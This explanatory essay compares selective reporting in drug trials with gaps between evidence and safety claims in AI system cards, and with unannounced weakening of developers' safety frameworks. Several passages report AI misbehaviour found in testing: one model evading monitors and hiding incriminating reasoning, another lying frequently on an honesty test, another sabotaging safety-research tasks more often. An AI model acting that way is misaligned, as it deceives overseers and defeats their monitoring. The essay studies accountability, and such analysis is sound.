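*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published papers. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials the FDA had judged positive. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as though they were positive, and only three were published as negative. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA had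 judged 38 of all 74 (51%) positive. On average, the drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

Unpublished trials therefore distorted the record more than misreported ones did. Comparing papers with registry entries would have missed the unpublished trials, because they had no papers to compare. In the 11 misreported trials, the methods in the papers appeared to differ from the plans in the FDA's files.

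Turner and other colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 for four newer antidepressants. The FDA had judged 15 of 30 trials positive, and all 15 were published in journals. Of the other 15, seven were published with results that agreed with the FDA's, two were published as positive, and six were not published. Seven out of 15 is a large improvement on the three out of 36 in the 2008 study. Registration may have helped, as may the attention the 2008 study attracted, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

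Published results can also be checked against those posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. In a study of 110 trials cited by Prieto and colleagues, the primary outcome value differed between the registry and the paper in 20% of cases. The number of serious adverse events differed in 38 trials, and in 33 of these the registry listed more. Doctors who relied on the papers would have thought those treatments safer than the researchers' own data suggested.

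### Positive results before and after registration

If registration stopped researchers from switching outcomes freely, positive results should have become less common. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. But 12 of the later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, which researchers might once have presented as the main finding.

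This fits the theory, but it is a before-and-after comparison of a few dozen trials from one funder. Standard care for heart disease improved over the same decades, so a new treatment had less room to do better, and earlier researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest benefits. The editors' rule also came only in 2005, well after the dividing line.

Won and colleagues looked for a similar effect among 169 acupuncture trials published between 2013 and 2017. Registered trials were not significantly more or less likely than unregistered ones to report a positive primary outcome. This is weak evidence against Kaplan and Irvin's explanation, because many of the acupuncture researchers had registered late and others had switched outcomes anyway. But it does suggest that registration alone is not enough to change what researchers report.

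### Overdue results

Checking whether a trial has posted any results is much easier than comparing outcomes, because a computer can do it from the dates. In February 2018, campaigners launched the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a website that does this for trials covered by the US law (RAPS, 2018). It uses data from ClinicalTrials.gov to list overdue trials, rank their sponsors and estimate the fines that the government could have imposed. Its makers at Oxford explain in *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* that they built it because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance.

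By August 2018, 747 of 1,249 trials (60%) had reported as the law required, according to Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. Aug. 24, 2018. Thomas Wicks* (2018). In June 2020 the tracker listed 2,050 trials with missing results, according to TranspariMED's *FDA leaves $10 billion in fines uncollected* (2020). The site was still updating its data in November 2026.

The latest overall figure comes from the FDA (2026), which announced in April that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered by the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. This isn't comparable with the 40% that had not complied in August 2018. The tracker applied its own test of which trials were due, and the FDA did not state what period its analysis covered, as the law firm King & Spalding pointed out in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). The FDA's commissioner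 accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Some surely do, but a missing result could also be due to neglect.

Neglect may explain much of the problem in universities and hospitals. Among French trials completed in 2021, 69% of those in the private sector had results in a registry within three years, compared with 21% in the public sector, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026).

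### What made detection possible

All of these checks depended on a record made before the results were known, which many trials still lack. In a 2024 study cited by Prieto and colleagues, only 23% of 361 trials of exercise for back pain had been registered in advance. Among the cancer drug trials, the switching rate was 14% for those registered before recruiting patients and 24% for those registered afterwards. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but late registration can also hide switches, so the 24% may be too low. The record also has to be precise. If an entry gives the outcome only as "pain", researchers can later choose whichever pain scale and measurement date make the results look best.

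Someone other than the researchers has to hold the record of a trial's plan. The paper on one of the *Annals* trials said the protocol was available on request, but when COMPare's team asked for it, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential. *Annals* corrected the statement, but outsiders still could not see the protocol.

The record also needs a visible history of edits, as do the safety frameworks that AI developers revise. The PATHWAY-2 investigators defended their paper on the blood pressure trial by saying that they had registered every outcome before anyone saw the results by treatment group. If so, those results can't have influenced the choice. But the registry's history listed different outcomes in February and July 2015, and neither set matched the protocol from June. Under CONSORT, the paper should have explained these differences. In a study of 13,238 completed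 trials, also cited by Prieto and colleagues, changes to the registered primary outcome after a trial had ended were associated with significant results. That study depended on ClinicalTrials.gov keeping earlier versions of each entry.

Somebody must also have the time and money to make the comparison. Peer reviewers rarely do it. Kapp and colleagues followed 78 COVID-19 trials from preprint, the version released before peer review, to journal publication. In the trials they could compare, peer review had not undone any switches, and only one paper had gained an explanation. COMPare's team had planned to continue past the six weeks but stopped because of the workload and the rejected letters. Journals could do the job with less time and money, since an editor who notices a mismatch can ask the authors about it.

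Finally, detection has little effect on behaviour unless a consequence follows. The editors' 2005 rule worked because researchers wanted to publish. The FDA's warnings seem to work too. After the agency sent 57 preliminary notices about missing information, the median time to submission was 22 days, according to a study reported by RAPS. That is quick for overdue information, though the agency chose whom to warn, and other sponsors might respond more slowly.

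The FDA has used its stronger powers much less. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it can fine a sponsor up to $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million for a single trial that is a year late. Campaigners petitioned the agency to enforce the law more strictly, and it agreed to publish its preliminary notices but would not commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In July 2026 the list of formal notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page had eight names, going back to 2021, and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the agency sent letters to two more companies in October. In March it had sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials.

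## System cards whose evidence does not support the safety conclusion

Readers can check a medical paper for spin by comparing its conclusion with the trial's primary outcome, but system cards rarely identify a primary outcome. A developer runs dozens of tests, reports the scores and states whether the model is dangerous, leaving readers to work out how the scores led to that conclusion.

### From test score to safety conclusion

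A complete safety argument includes a test result, a threshold, a reason to think danger begins at that threshold, and a conclusion. In an invented example, a model answers 40% of a set of laboratory questions correctly, and its developer concludes that it could not help a novice make a weapon. The 40% means little without a threshold, such as the 60% that trained biologists score. The developer also needs a reason for choosing that threshold, such as evidence that novices fail at the practical work when their helper scores below it. If the developer leaves out the threshold and the reason for it, nobody else can tell whether a score of 70% would have changed the conclusion.

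The argument also depends on good elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a test only because the testers gave it too few attempts or withheld a tool that real users would have.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI (HAI) advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what it tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Critics of system cards have focused on the last question.

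### Strong scores without an explanation

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He found that the models' scores often looked strong and the companies usually didn't explain why such scores indicated safety.

OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. It noted that scores on one were approaching the maximum, and that o3 matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it didn't explain why they weren't already past that point. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones mattered.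 It also repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a less capable model could still be dangerous too.

Stein-Perlman also thought that poor elicitation was making models look weaker than they were. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. He called his examples cherry-picked because companies hide most of their methods, so the examples show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

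A system card's safety conclusion can be correct even when its evidence doesn't support it. Stein-Perlman believed that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, even though the company's tests had not ruled them out. He also accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, although the company hadn't explained what score would change its conclusion.

### A 2026 system card, step by step

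In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic concludes that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not cross "CB-2", the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic ran two automated tests of biological design and prediction with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. For one test, it set two benchmarks of "notable capability" using scores from 57 skilled people, one at the 75th percentile and the other at the best score. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both parts of that test, and Anthropic judged that the model matched the top performers in the US labour market. The model also passed the benchmark on the other test.

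Anthropic describes these tests as "necessary but insufficient" indicators. A low score would have supported the safety claim, because the model would lack a skill that a weapons designer needs. Mythos 5.1 scored highly, which does not show whether the model is safe, since it may still lack other necessary skills. Anthropic therefore needed other evidence for its conclusion.

The most direct evidence came from an exercise on protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to produce a plan. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a generalist on the other three. If the model can replace specialists, generalists should do about as well as specialists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the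 best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the contractor that ran the exercise agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. Five teams are too few to prove much, but the result counts against the safety claim.

Experts who tested the model for dangerous capabilities were less impressed. Biologists gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. No expert has yet given any model a 4 in Anthropic's tests.

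Anthropic ultimately relied on four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying. The model rarely produces new ideas, extends a user's weak plan instead of challenging it, sometimes misreports the scientific literature, and gives estimates without indicating how uncertain they are. These weaknesses matter because original ideas and good judgment are much of what a world-leading specialist offers. In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had added that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. Anthropic knew this effect best from software engineering and believed that it also held for biology.

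| Step | What Anthropic published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | Scores, rating scales and summaries of the experts' findings | The content of the two automated tests, which Anthropic relies on models not having seen |
| Threshold | A definition of CB-2 in words, and numerical benchmarks of "notable capability" | A result that would count as crossing CB-2 |
| Reason | Why the automated tests are relevant, and which weaknesses disqualify the model | How far the model would have to improve before they no longer did |
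| Conclusion | The model falls short of CB-2, with some uncertainty | How much weight each piece of evidence carried |

The conclusion is a reasonable expert judgment, but it doesn't follow from the published results, and another expert could disagree based on the same results. In addition, the experts mostly used an earlier version of the model without its safeguards. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version and writes that this modestly reduces its confidence.

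### When models outgrow the tests

As models reach the top of more tests, developers have to rely more on judgment. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards by asking it to run an online influence campaign. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models were near the top of the scale and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons for doubt, but they also mean that no score on this test, however high, could have shown the model to be dangerous.

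Anthropic has also stopped using many of its automated tests of AI research skills, because recent models beat the best human scores. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with Mythos 5.1 to conclude that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It based its related claim, that AI has not doubled the pace of its progress, on internal measures, many of which it redacted from the public version of its August risk report. Outsiders therefore cannot check that claim, though they can at least dispute Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons.

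An outside evaluator with access to internal information can partly fill that gap. The card for Mythos 5.2 includes a summary by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR called the model a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be verified, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR based this on API access and some information from Anthropic, and refers readers to a later assessment for which it had much more internal information. It did the work under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the summary. A named evaluator's summary is better than an anonymous mention of "external testing", but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

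### When developers assume the danger is real

Developers sometimes err on the side of caution when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, though it acknowledged that it was hard to be sure. It judged the model to be below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It listed the strongest evidence on each side, including an earlier version of the crop exercise in which two of three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. It also acknowledged that it could not test the model's biological designs in practice. Despite judging the model to be below the threshold, it restricted access to advanced biology in Fable 5, the public version.

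OpenAI has been cautious about cyberattacks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it explained that it counts a model as "Critical" if, without close human guidance, the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had written in an earlier announcement that it "cannot rule out" this level of capability, and it later concluded that Astra had reached it.

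OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also reports bad news prominently. It lists Astra being harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol among the seven points OpenAI considers most important. Astra has more control over its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

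Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, it has to show that its safeguards will prevent the harm. This requires showing which attackers the safeguards can stop, that these include the attackers who matter, and that the safeguards are always on.

Stein-Perlman examined such arguments in a later review, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all accepted that their best models might help people make biological weapons. He thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, but not a complete case for safety. It was unclear whether the filters were always running. Google DeepMind gave almost no information about its safeguards. xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

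The companies also have to stop criminals from stealing the model's weights, since a thief could run the model without filters. Anthropic claimed to be highly protected against organised cybercrime groups, but its security standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman objected that many outsiders could get in by hacking one of those insiders. OpenAI said it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk but didn't say which kinds of attackers it meant. xAI claimed that its security would stop a motivated attacker without state backing, which Stein-Perlman found very implausible. Google DeepMind claimed only a modest level of security and offered no justification. He found the claim entirely credible but thought that level of security was too low for the risk.

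### Three counts of what outsiders can verify

Three counts from 2026 give some idea of how common these problems are, though they measure how well developers support or document their claims, not how many claims are true.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and used a six-field rubric to assess whether an outsider could validate each claim from only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims (about 13) were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to evaluate the claim. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of all such claims, the true share of verifiable claims could easily be anywhere from 13% to 33%.

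In a larger study, *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule found 38.1% well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims had weaker support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

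The confidence interval for the overall figure is 33.5% to 42.8%. It reflects chance variation in which claims were included, but a stricter or more lenient grader could move the result further. Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, so the 26.3% is not an estimate for the long system cards of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, looked more narrowly at whether reports include the basic settings needed to run a test again, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. In a database of about 102,000 results, they found 180 cases in which both the developer and an outside party had reported on the same model and benchmark. On average, the developers' reports included 0.0% of the basic settings, and the outside parties' reports included only 16.6%.

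Different settings can produce different scores. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The 0.0% figure may understate how much developers disclose. The database draws on automatic converters, leaderboards and volunteers, so it could miss a setting that a developer published only in a long PDF. It also covers benchmarks of all kinds, and independent reporting was more common for safety benchmarks than for most others. Filling in every field would not guarantee that someone could repeat the test, since the list leaves out details such as hardware.

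The claims that failed Chaudhury's rubric are unverifiable, but they could all be true, and a claim that passed could prove false when checked.

A developer can fill in every section of a system card without explaining why its results indicate safety. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated system that used language models to score how completely developers had documented 50 models. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. But Stein-Perlman found xAI's security claim very implausible.

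### Reassuring summaries and worse results

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's researchers assessed the documents and did not test the models. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal tools, very large amounts of computing power or settings that the public API doesn't offer. The OpenAI and Google cards had similar problems, and Anthropic gave more information than either company about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination (test material in the training data).

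Simula's most serious criticism was that Anthropic had reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula also pointed to weaker resistance to prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and worse handling of conversations about self-harm. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

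The criticism is fair for the first of these findings. Anthropic's executive summary describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of other developers' models, but doesn't mention the sevenfold increase. How alarming that increase is depends on the original rate, which Simula's summary leaves out. The criticism is weaker for self-harm, because the executive summary reports the decline and says new instructions on claude.ai largely dealt with it. On prompt injection, the executive summary gives only the good news, the best result yet on one outside benchmark. Both accounts could be accurate if they refer to different tests.

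Simula also objected to a measure that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. The measure appears to be a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. When Anthropic corrected the card after release, it also described a different version of the measure, which sends such requests to an Opus model and notifies users in Anthropic's apps.

### How far the comparison with medical spin holds

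Some safety conclusions go beyond the results. A developer that finds no dangerous capability in a weak test and concludes that there is none makes the same mistake as researchers who call two drugs equally good after a trial finds no significant difference between them.

Unlike a drug company, which usually hopes that its trial will find an effect, a developer testing for dangerous capabilities hopes to find nothing, so a weak test works in its favour. A closer medical parallel is a trial too small to detect a side effect, followed by a paper that calls the drug safe.

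Spin is also much harder to measure in system cards than in medical trials. Boutron and colleagues included only trials with a clear primary outcome. A coder reading a system card would first have to decide which of dozens of tests mattered most, and that choice could determine whether the card was classified as containing spin. The three counts of verifiability therefore can't be compared with the rates of spin in medical papers.

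Developers set some thresholds before they test a model, but they can change them from one card to the next. In June, Anthropic defined "high concern" on one automated biology test as beating every screening method for at least one of ten targets. In September, Anthropic defined it as meeting every criterion for all ten targets with every method, which is much harder. It didn't explain the change. The new wording may correct a mistake, since under the old wording a model could reach "high concern" without meeting the definition of "low concern". The change didn't affect the safeguards, because Anthropic was already treating the model as able to help with known weapons.

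A trial registry would have dated the change and kept the old definition beside the new one. Outsiders can seldom compare the two for AI tests. Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a preregistered test plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

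## Safety commitments that change between promise and release

AI developers rarely register a test plan in advance, but a safety framework works somewhat like a clinical trial protocol. It sets out what a company will test for and how it will respond to the results, so outsiders can compare those promises with what the company did.

Companies have good reasons to revise a safety framework, because it covers every model they make over several years, whereas a trial protocol covers only one trial. As with trials, a change is legitimate if it is declared, but an undeclared change misleads anyone still relying on the old promise. COMPare used this distinction to check medical papers, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) used it to check safety frameworks.

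### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu collected the public versions of frameworks from the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The collection has 43 framework files and nine related documents. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive, which saves old copies of web pages.

Seven of the developers had issued more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". For each one, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Including new commitments, there were 710 entries.

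A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope, such as which models or risks the commitment covers
- the threshold or trigger
- the actor, such as an outside tester
- the strength of the obligation, as when "will" becomes "may"
- what the company will disclose, and to whom
- the consequence of a given result

Zhu then read the company's own account of each revision, usually a changelog or an announcement. A change is "announced" if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta, for example, changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change in its changelog.

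A change is "partially announced" if the account identifies the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not how it changed. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader couldn't tell from it whether the discussions would become more or less frequent.

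Developers make other changes without announcing them. In its 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models. The 2025 version leaves outside evaluations to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

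- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes between the two versions of its framework. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The rate of unannounced changes is 57% (24 of 42) on the strict measure, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, and 24% (10 of 42) on the lenient measure, which counts them as announced.

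### How much companies leave out

Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%; 95% confidence interval 59% to 69%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%; 26% to 35%) on the lenient reading. For the third of changes that were silent only on the strict reading, a reader would know roughly where to look but not what had changed.

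| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

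xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves them out of the rate, so a company that explains nothing doesn't make the overall figure worse. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides a framework. If a company loosens three related promises and mentions only their general subject, that can count as three unannounced changes or as one. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

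Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 changes were silent on the strict reading. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower rates of silent changes, but eight revisions are too few to be confident about that pattern, or to show whether itemised changelogs (61% silent) are better than narrative announcements (70%).

### Most changes weaken a commitment

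Across all twelve revisions, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of those changes (75%), they weakened or removed the commitment or moved it elsewhere. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but leaving those out only lowers the share to 70%.

The 75% figure does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall, let alone 75% weaker, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes. A minor reporting duty also counts as much as a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

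Some of the changes weakened commitments in important ways. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu could not find this change in the company's account. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It later removed the number and the dates, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

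On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% compared with 30%. Companies seem about as likely to allude to a weakening as to a strengthening, but they are vaguer about weakenings.

The p-value of 0.022 overstates the evidence for this gap because the test treats every change as independent. The same people usually write about all the changes in a revision, so their habits affect many changes at once. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, though OpenAI's had only two strengthenings to compare. Zhu doesn't infer a motive and notes that the people who write changelogs may simply be keener on the new measures.

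Companies can also have respectable reasons for weakening a promise. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very expensive slowdown. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But a promise that is too burdensome to keep can bias the tests that are supposed to trigger it, and a weaker promise might lead to more honest testing.

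This is an argument for changing the promise openly, as Anthropic did with its main change in version 3.0. The company explained at length why it was dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. It now promises to delay development for safety reasons only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. The explanation is less helpful on smaller changes. For example, Zhu found no mention that Anthropic had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

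### What a marked-up version adds

A company can avoid these omissions by publishing a redline, a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that has done this, for five of its revisions. A redlined revision has a silent revision rate of zero by definition, because readers can see every change.

To test this, Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions, Anthropic's 3.0 to 3.1, in full. It contained 61 commitments and five material changes, and the redline marked all five. Anthropic also described the revision in a changelog and a version history, but with only those two accounts, two of the five changes would have counted as silent on the strict reading.

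A rate of zero is a little generous, since readers still have to work out which edits matter. For two of the five changes, Anthropic did not state publicly whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu therefore recommends that developers list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which is more than Californian or EU rules require.

Keeping old versions available may matter even more than publishing a redline, because anyone with both versions can make a redline in seconds with ordinary software. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an altered file that had the same version number. The old text covered models that matched or exceeded the most capable ones. Meta deleted "match or", so the new text covers only models that exceed them. Zhu could compare the two because the Internet Archive had kept the earlier file. Anthropic lists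 the changes to a separate compliance document but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list.

### How reliable the coding is

Anthropic's Claude made the first pass at coding the entries in Zhu's study, following Zhu's written rules, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. Codes from three more Claude runs differed from the reviewed codes on 249 entries, which Zhu examined again. No other person coded the documents independently.

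Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries as a further check. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less closely on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. Agreement on that question was 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. On the sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes.

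The strict rate fell only slightly as Zhu revised the codes, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. The finding that companies don't clearly explain most changes is therefore much more reliable than any exact figure for how many they don't mention at all.

All the coders also used rules written by someone with a hypothesis to test, and all the models came from one of the companies under study. Independent human coders would be a better check, and Zhu has published the materials they would need. The study has no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 64% is high for documents of this kind.

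### The missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can break a promise without changing its wording, and comparing versions of its framework won't reveal this. In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a safety report.

*Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) compares a Google model's release with three earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than any then available. The reports were to cover safety tests, including those for dangerous capabilities, and important limits on how people should use the model. Google accepted similar reporting commitments in a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

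A Google DeepMind spokesperson first replied on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but Google still had not published a model card by 9 April. The company didn't answer when asked whether it had submitted the model to government evaluators in the UK or US, though it had promised in Seoul to explain the role of outsiders in its risk assessments.

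The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote don't set a deadline, so Google could argue that it published the report late without breaking its promise. That defence is weak because the report is meant to tell people how to use the model safely, and they need that information when they start using it. Until the report came out, the public could not check Google's claim that it had tested the model.

Google later published the test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro that Stein-Perlman reviewed. It kept its promise to disclose results, but did so late and without human scores for comparison.

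Google was not the only company to publish late. OpenAI released the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the tool itself.

### A threshold that lasted a week

Sometimes a company publishes a rule and then decides it doesn't apply to the model it wants to release. In August 2025 xAI published a framework in which it committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty.

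One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a coding agent, because the agent takes actions as well as answering questions. The objection is fair, and an exemption for coding models would have been more convincing if xAI had put it in the framework before the model failed the test.

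In June 2026 xAI replaced the numerical limit with general criteria for acceptable risk. Zhu found no account of that change either. A reader without the old text would not know that xAI had ever set a numerical limit.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards this rating required, and had therefore broken SB 53, a new California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

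The disputed safeguards are against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" before the company widely uses a model rated High in cybersecurity internally. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

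The framework gives some support to OpenAI's reading. It lists each safeguard beside the risk it is meant to reduce. One of the risks in this row is that a model could get around OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring, and the description of that risk begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If a model can't act alone for long, it may not pose this risk, and the safeguard would be of little use.

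But the condition is in the description of the risk, and the instruction itself has no such exception. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI should have assessed the model's autonomy as part of its case for those safeguards, rather than using a lack of autonomy as a reason not to make the case.

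Critics thought the wording was clear. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). An earlier commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said the rule "probably" required misalignment safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, but that "probably" is some evidence that the wording was unclear before anyone had a stake in the dispute.

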